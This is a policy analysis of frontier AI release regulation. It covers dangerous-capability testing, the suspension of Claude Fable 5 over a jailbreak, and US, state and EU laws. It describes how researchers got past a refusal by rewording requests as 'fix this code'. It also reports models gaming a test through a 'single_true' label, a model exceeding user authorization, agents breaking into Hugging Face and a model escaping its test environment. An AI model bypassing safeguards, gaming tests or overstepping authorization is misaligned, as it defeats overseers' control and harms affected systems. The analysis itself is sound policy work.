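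OpenAI still classed Astra as High in September 2026. Astra scored above the experts' threshold on three of the four tests in the table when refusals count as correct, though OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be useful. In SecureBio's own testing, Astra scored 57.8 percent on the virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. The 36 human virologists who took it averaged 22.1 percent. But Astra was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens and did worse on another test.

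The next level up, "Critical", includes helping an expert to create a dangerous new pathogen, and its thresholds are much less firmly grounded. Nobody can safely test for that ability directly, so OpenAI uses substitute tasks, such as predicting how single changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on this task, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that setting it was difficult. Astra also fell short on the other three tests at this level. These results are evidence that the model is not close to designing a new virus, but a different panel might well have set different thresholds.

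The tests can be faulty. OpenAI retired one in which the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target. The designers had not specified how many answers were correct, but some versions of the model inferred the number from a label in the test software that contained "single_true".

### What testers have found in cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it decided that the model had. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

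The main evidence was the browser attack and a similar test on an operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI's own staff ran both tests and withheld the names of the products. That is reasonable while the makers repair them, but it leaves outsiders little to check.

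Irregular, a security company that OpenAI hired, supported only part of the conclusion at launch. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. These results are good evidence of a large improvement, but weaker evidence that Astra could defeat the well-protected systems that the definition of Critical is about.

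Stronger outside evidence came three months after the release. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defenses and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the original GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

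The original Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, so if AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, at least six of the 11 successes would have been failures. The model had been available to customers since September, yet the result was new to AISI, which had built the test. The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, reports AISI's view that the models' behavior supports OpenAI's Critical rating. It also reports that progress had exceeded AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them during the year.

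Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons to interpret the test cautiously. The models had no safeguards, and the network had automatic defenses but no security staff to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off an important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A network setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

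The harm depends on safeguards, defenders and the attacker's patience as well as the ability AISI measured. A regulator could have used the finding to demand stronger safeguards, but would have needed more evidence to decide whether to allow the release.

### Two decisions that testing changed

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in August while it strengthened the model's protections. It then limited what ordinary customers could do with the model. The advanced cybersecurity functions went first to a small group of testers, and OpenAI planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access program for defenders. On a set of tasks that required showing that a flaw was exploitable, Astra completed 2.4 percent with the standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the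 safeguards could also mistakenly stop customers' long tasks that had nothing to do with security.

The other decision concerned GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorized it to do. About seven weeks later, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale, judging by the dates in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish report on the Zero Energy results. OpenAI told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the version on sale had stricter safeguards.

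No law required either decision. Opponents of regulation before release can fairly say that a company's own tests were enough to hold back one model and restrict another. Advocates can say that the same tests would have given a regulator something definite to act on, which weakens the claim that testing is too crude to support a rule. The GPT-6.1 decision is less relevant to the deployment safety problem than it looks, because the trouble was the model's own behavior, not customers getting past its safeguards.

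Both decisions came from one company in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when it had unusually strong reasons to be careful. A developer that tests a model, dislikes the result and releases it anyway has no reason to announce it. Testers also had to work to the company's schedule. AISI did not finish its planned tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent, and it said a lack of time had limited the depth of its analysis. A legal minimum testing period would deal with that problem even if nobody had the power to refuse the release.

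### A record of predictions

Testers and their critics could settle much of their disagreement by comparing predictions made before release with later results. Before each release, the developer and an outside team would publish a short list of dangerous abilities and estimate how likely it was that anyone would get the model to show each one within a year. Other experts would retest the model after three, six and twelve months, using the best prompts, tools and agent software then available. Investigators of serious crimes would record which abilities the attackers had used.

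Counting disasters would not be enough to show how well testing works, because they are rare. If one release in ten led to a severe misuse, there would still be about a 4 percent chance of 30 releases in a row without one. Retesting models would give an answer much sooner. Suppose that testers examine 40 models and rule out 200 abilities. If retests a year later find four of those abilities, the original tests missed 2 percent, and an approval process that relied on them would rarely let a dangerous model through. If retests find 60, the original tests missed 30 percent, and approval before release would mean very little, as critics argue.

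The record would also have to show whether the warnings were justified. If testers rate a model dangerous and the developer holds it back, nobody outside the company can misuse it, so no later misuse can confirm the rating. The best available substitute is to watch whether attackers use a model with similar abilities that another company releases. If they make little use of it even when its safeguards are weak, the abilities the testers measured matter less than the testers thought.

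AISI's forecast about Zero Energy is the sort of entry such a record needs, because it was public, dated and could turn out to be wrong. The models were more capable than the experts expected, which is the kind of error that worries advocates of a gate. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra has held up better so far, although the only outside test that strongly supports it was run on a network that nobody was defending.

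## Whether a release can be reversed

Testing before release will miss some dangerous abilities, and how much that matters depends on whether the developer can undo the release. If developers could always withdraw a dangerous model before anyone did much harm with it, a government would have little reason to delay releases. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to keep the legal and technical means to roll a model back on short notice, though they did not rely on withdrawal alone.

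### What a developer can change on a hosted model

*Deployment corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, borrows from cybersecurity, where companies plan for break-ins before they happen. It describes five kinds of correction that a developer can make to a model on computers it controls. None of them can be applied to weights that people have downloaded.

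| Correction | On a hosted model | On downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban some accounts, or keep access only for an approved list | The developer does not know who has a copy |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests or answers per hour | The speed depends on the user's own hardware |
| Restrict abilities | Add a filter, retrain the model, or remove fine-tuning and other features | Users can ignore the new version and leave out the filter |
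| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications and penalize customers who break the rule | The rule still exists, but the developer cannot see who breaks it |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market or delete it | Existing copies keep working |

The milder corrections let a developer act on weak evidence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest responding to an uncertain alarm with a small measure, such as an extra filter, and keeping a shutdown for serious cases. In one of their hypothetical examples, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour. This makes agents that used to stall after a few minutes useful, including to people trying to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, then lifts it again some months later, after identifying the culprits.

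Some failures happen too fast for much deliberation. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want some corrections to trigger automatically and junior staff to have authority in an emergency. In another of their examples, a security team concludes at five in the morning that something has hijacked customers' requests, and the team shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep.

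A model gets harder to withdraw the longer it has been in use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had come to rely on either. Switching off a model that has spent two years inside hospital software could itself hurt people. Anderljung and colleagues advised against building a model into services where sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, unless strong measures were in place to cope with it. The advice is sensible but can be hard to follow, because a developer does not always know what its business customers have built.

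A company that withdraws a model may also lose customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues thought companies might need regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to withdraw models as often as they should.

### Once the weights are public

A developer that finds a flaw in a downloadable model can publish a corrected version. Honest users may install it, but anyone who wants to use the flaw will keep the old file. This is why O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their plan. Anderljung and colleagues compared the problem to newly found software flaws, which security researchers keep secret until the maker has a fix ready. They suggested that developers hold back the weights of potentially dangerous models until they can show that release is safe.

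One example is StyleGAN, a program that generates realistic images of people who do not exist. The chip company NVIDIA made it freely available in February 2019. Later that year, investigators found fake social media accounts using its images, and by then NVIDIA could not disable the copies people had downloaded.

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but this restricts access to the model's capabilities only until competitors catch up. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly matched or improved on a new result within one or two years. Withdrawing a hosted model therefore gives defenders more time, though that time may be getting shorter.

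Published weights can also force another company to withdraw its model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine that one company's model leaks and people use it to invent attacks on a second company's filters faster than that company can fix them. The second company would have to withdraw its own model, while the leaked one would stay in circulation.

If a model's weights are too dangerous to circulate freely, the law has to stop the developer before it publishes them. Defenses at the point of harm would still work after publication, but no order to the developer would. The argument for pre-release regulation is therefore much stronger for published weights than for hosted access, where the developer can still correct a mistake after release.

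### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest test of withdrawing a hosted model came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners that used it to defend software. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A government review before release might therefore well have allowed the release.

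At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. This was a restriction on users in the scheme above, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it shut both models down for everyone.

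The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, described running a script that sent Fable a request about once a minute. The last successful request was just before 9:58 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the directive arrived. The next returned an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic kept running. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended preparing this kind of fallback.

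The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's guardrails that gave it the abilities of Mythos. The partner was Amazon, according to Gold's (2026) CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it was warning about a product it offered. The warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the officials reportedly concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

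A jailbreak of Fable does not fully explain the order, because the order also covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was released only to selected partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

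The models came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, and more than 100 American institutions could use Mythos again. He did not mention Fable in the letter. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Fable became publicly available again on 1 July, while Mythos stayed limited to selected organizations.

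According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter in the interim that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more innocent programming requests than before. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had ordered a model off the market over safeguards that its own experts rated highly.

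Anthropic also promised the government access to its most capable future models and their safeguards before releasing them broadly. It opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks in Fable that enable hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can use this channel without signing a confidentiality agreement, and that researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

### What the jailbreak added

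Anthropic's main defense was that the jailbreak added little risk. In its statement on the night of the order, it called the jailbreak narrow and said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Its later account was somewhat less reassuring because it disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic added that every model it tried could write the same code, including its small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results while trying to get that product back on sale or just after succeeding.

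Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first program to reward people who report security flaws, read the research at Anthropic's request. She describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security. The researchers gave Fable openly available code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked it to review the code for security issues. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

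Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. That is hard to accept, since the model had refused one request and then did much the same job when the researchers reworded it. Anthropic itself treats the case as a minor jailbreak. It says it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and that the technique unlocked only requests within that margin. But Moussouris's more important point, that a model unable to do this work would be worse at repairing software, still holds.

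More than a hundred security experts asked the government to rescind the order, according to Techzine. They wrote in an open letter that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris, who signed it, believed that she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's research. If she was right, the other signatories were giving informed opinions about AI and security without having read that research.

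The two sides used different baselines. The government compared the jailbroken Fable with the version Anthropic had meant the public to have, while Anthropic compared it with other models that anyone could already use. Anthropic's comparison was the right one by the standard in Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 proposal, which counts an ability as dangerous only if the model significantly increases risk compared with what people could do without it.

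But Anthropic's tests don't settle the matter. The researchers had used known and planted flaws, and if even a small model can find and exploit them, the tasks were easy. The worry was that the same technique would let the public use Fable for work that only Mythos does well, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. Trying the technique on tasks that Mythos can do and Opus 4.8 cannot would test this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the tests it describes only repeat the findings in Amazon's report.

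The repair seems to have limited value whichever side was right. Requests that the new filter blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same code. If so, the filter barely hinders attackers and makes Fable more annoying for programmers. If officials were right that Fable does the work better, the filter is useful, but only against a technique that Amazon had already reported.

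### Hours to withdraw, weeks to restore

The episode is good evidence that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn quickly. Anthropic disagreed with the order and had customers around the world, but it cut off access the same evening. People who say hosted releases are reversible can fairly cite this.

The way the government used its power is a warning, because it relied on rules that may not cover hosted models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Reddie explains that lawmakers designed such controls for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. A hosted model's weights stay on American servers, and only access to its abilities crosses the border. Letting a foreigner inside the country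 use the model could count as a "deemed export", but lawyers dispute whether the existing rules cover this.

Reddie also points out that these restrictions have so far not applied to openly published weights, because nobody can contain them after publication. In practice, the law applied to a model that its developer could recall but not to models that nobody can recall.

The government gave little public justification. Anthropic says the directive contained no specific details of the security concern and that, by that evening, the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner, who favors closer scrutiny of AI, accepted that export restrictions might sometimes be justified but said they needed a transparent process with clear rules, which he called on Congress to write into law. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under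 a statute. Some bills would create emergency orders, which might at least require officials to state their reasons.

Every legitimate user lost access to Fable for more than two weeks, including security staff who wanted it to find flaws before criminals did. Companies whose software called the model automatically had to find a substitute, and European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington. The order did not cover OpenAI's comparable tools, so malicious users could have switched to those as easily as honest ones.

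A review before launch would also have kept customers waiting, but it would not have broken anything they had already built. However, such a review delays every model it covers, while a withdrawal interrupts only those that come under suspicion. Which does less harm depends largely on how often the suspicion is mistaken. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could keep a new model on the market. That is probably right, since the British testers reported in December 2025 that they had found a universal jailbreak, a more serious kind, in every system they had tested. Following O'Brien and colleagues' advice to begin with the mildest correction would have meant improving the filter, which is what ended the dispute eighteen days later.

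### Before the switch-off

Withdrawing a model ends access to it but does not take back what people have already obtained. If somebody used Fable between 9 and 12 June to find a flaw in a bank's software, they still knew about the flaw on 13 June. Nobody has shown publicly whether anything like this happened. Anthropic said it had received no report of a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but that does not show that there was none. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so it could have searched the data from those three days for Amazon's technique, but neither of its two posts mentions such a search.

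How soon someone notices a danger matters far more than how fast the developer can act on it. Suppose each day a model is available carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody gets a workable recipe for a pathogen from it. If the developer withdraws the model after three days, the total risk is about 0.3 percent. If nobody notices until day 300, the risk is about 26 percent (1 − 0.999^300). Whether the shutdown takes one hour or five makes almost no difference.

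Three days may be close to the best case for noticing a problem. Amazon's researchers were looking for a weakness, and the company told the government when they found one. Criminals who found the same technique would have kept it secret, and the developer would have had to detect them through monitoring. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later, OpenAI suspected nothing until eight days after the attack began, although it had started on the company's own computers.

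The June case was also easy in two other respects. Anthropic took Fable offline three days after its release, about as quickly as Meta withdrew Galactica, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic was also acting under a legal order, so its speed doesn't show whether a company would voluntarily switch off a model that earned it billions of dollars a year.

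## What lawmakers have required and proposed

When the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Fable in June 2026, it used export controls because Congress had passed no law written for dangerous AI models, and Congress still hasn't. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that mostly require testing and disclosure. The main American bills would add a power to suspend a model in an emergency. Few legislators have proposed requiring a licence to release a model, and few have cited unreliable safeguards as their main reason for acting.

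### Licences, promises and a veto

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, made the clearest early proposal for a licence. Under their framework, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents.

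The framework did not mention jailbreaks, but some of its supporters did. In their open letter *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, Encode Justice, a youth movement, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, cited early reports that people had jailbroken GPT-4 to get bomb-making instructions. They asked Congress to forbid the release of an advanced system unless its developer could show that it was safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Congress did not act, and in 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a less demanding bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and require developers to take part in the testing before releasing one.

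The White House at first relied on commitments that nobody could enforce. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to test models before release with outside help, protect unreleased weights from theft, and share information about attempts to get around safeguards.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government their plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. It gave the government no power to stop a release. The order came closer than any other American measure to adopting the deployment-safety argument. It counted a model as potentially dangerous even if the developer had added safeguards to keep users from its unsafe abilities, and it warned that people could remove the safeguards from published weights. President Trump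 revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

California's legislature went further in August 2024. SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing a licence. They would also have had to be able to shut down every copy they controlled and to consider what other people might do by modifying the model. For serious violations, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations.

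Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, an objection close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context. He did not dispute that safeguards can fail, and he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had obtained some amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

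Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Regulating models by size therefore cannot have been a decisive objection for him by then. SB 53 requires developers to publish their precautions, whereas SB 1047 could have required them to hold a model back.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold but does not need the Commission's consent to release the model.

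From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model without showing that a disaster is imminent, so this power is broader than the emergency orders in the American bills below.

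Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the Commission received in July 2025. Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The promise about safeguards is the most direct response in European rules to the problem of safeguards that can be bypassed. The developer sets the criteria for "acceptable", though the Commission can challenge its judgment. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

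### The state laws

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it releases the model. Because the report can come out on release day, officials may have no time to read it before the model is out.

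Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which partly addresses METR's concern about unreleased models. The law protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company it applies to.

Two features of California's law limit what the state can learn about weak safeguards. Developers choose their own risk thresholds, so a company with lax thresholds complies if it publishes and follows them. The law also does not include jailbreaks among the incidents that developers must report. Those incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk, a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk, and death or injury caused by theft of model weights or loss of control. If a tester found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, this part of the law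 would not require the company to tell the state.

New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, California's law inspired the frameworks in both New York and Illinois.

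Even disclosure laws meet resistance. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, later defeated a sitting senator in a primary. An executive order of December 2025 had already created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The director of the privacy group EPIC says the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

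### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Republican of California, and Lori Trahan, Democrat of Massachusetts, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July. It grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

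The bill has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the tier above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report by the time of release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an annual auditor; register; report on internal use, normally every three months |
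| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed outside verifier, who reports at least every six months |

Section 4, which contains the disclosure duties, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it on safety grounds, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. Breaches of the other duties in the section can each carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

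The section could still become a standard for release. A developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether to deploy a model, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements set limits on risk, developers would have to meet them before release. If they only made each developer state its own thresholds, the duty would be much like California's.

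Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would create independent verification organizations, private bodies licensed by the Under Secretary. They would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Their work would cover internal use as well as release. Unlike Ball's plan for private certification, the Act would protect verifiers, but not developers, from lawsuits. A victim could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

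A verifier cannot block a model. After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill lists no penalty for ignoring the recommendations, although later regulations might add one. The reports do not have to coincide with releases, so a company could launch a model the day after an assessment and wait almost six months for the next one. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, however, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

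Verifiers would also take time to put in place. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, officials would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If officials used all their time and granted a licence immediately afterwards, that deadline would fall in mid-2028.

### Emergency orders

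Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply to particular users or uses, or only while specified safeguards are missing. The Secretary could therefore require a better filter and leave the model on the market, the kind of graduated correction that O'Brien and colleagues recommended.

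The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. Suppose the Secretary issues an order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. If the developer requests one on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. To keep restricting the model, the Secretary must issue a final order backed by written findings.

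A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. Even without a renewal, a model could be off the market for 135 days. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator can go to prison for up to ten years.

Under this procedure, the Secretary would have had to give reasons for the Fable order, describe any available remedy and state the conditions for lifting the order. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so a judge would probably have had no chance to intervene.

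The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision seems meant to prevent improvised uses of other laws, but an administration could get around the limit by citing a different reason, such as keeping a model's abilities from foreign nationals.

The bill's definition of risk partly settles the dispute over whether rival models count as part of the baseline. It excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not rely on that exclusion by showing that a rival chatbot gives the same answers. The developer might still argue that the help was "publicly available", a phrase that appears elsewhere in the definition and could include rival chatbots.

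The scope of the Secretary's power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, and an imminent one as "present or impending". Under a literal reading, a model that creates a material risk today would qualify, even if nobody is planning an attack. The Secretary could then act against almost any model with serious abilities and weak safeguards. If courts instead required signs of an approaching disaster, the power would be of little use against a terrorist who gives no warning.

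Officials also have to learn of a danger before they can use an emergency power. As in California, a jailbreak by itself is not a critical incident under the bill, though theft of weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. A verifier that learned of a serious jailbreak would have to report it within seven days if the jailbreak invalidated an earlier finding that the safeguards were adequate, but smaller developers have no verifier. Orders bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them, so strangers running downloaded copies would be unaffected. But the bill treats publishing an existing model's weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report by the time the weights come out.

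In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors spoke of catastrophic risk, transparency and a single national standard, but did not present the bill as an answer to unreliable safeguards. The only incident they cited was that week's news that a model had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Representative Suhas Subramanyan called the bill imperfect but wanted something that could pass.

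The bill will expire if it has not passed by January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers after winning them in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Trahan published a summary of the new version on 19 November but not the full text. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, but she now wants a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place.

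### Other federal proposals

President Trump's June 2026 order left testing before release voluntary. Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters' reporting, describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

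These terms would combine a mandatory standard with a veto. The plan is weaker than a licence because a developer would not have to wait for consent, but using the veto might not require an emergency. Much depends on how the senators define "unsafe" and who runs the tests. They were still arguing about both in mid-September and had published no text. Cruz will also lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee when the Democrats take over.

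Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects him to push for the bill in the new Congress. Of these proposals, the bill comes closest to relying only on enforcement after release, because the order follows an incident. The order could prevent a repeat of the incident, as long as the developer still controls the model.

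The same survey describes two proposals that deal more directly with safeguards. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing models, and would prohibit software meant to bypass safety controls. The prohibition would put a duty on attackers as well as developers, but it could also discourage honest testers, some of whom may already fear lawsuits, unless Congress exempts them. Representative Deborah Ross's bill would support voluntary reporting of flaws in AI systems, which might help companies learn of jailbreaks sooner.

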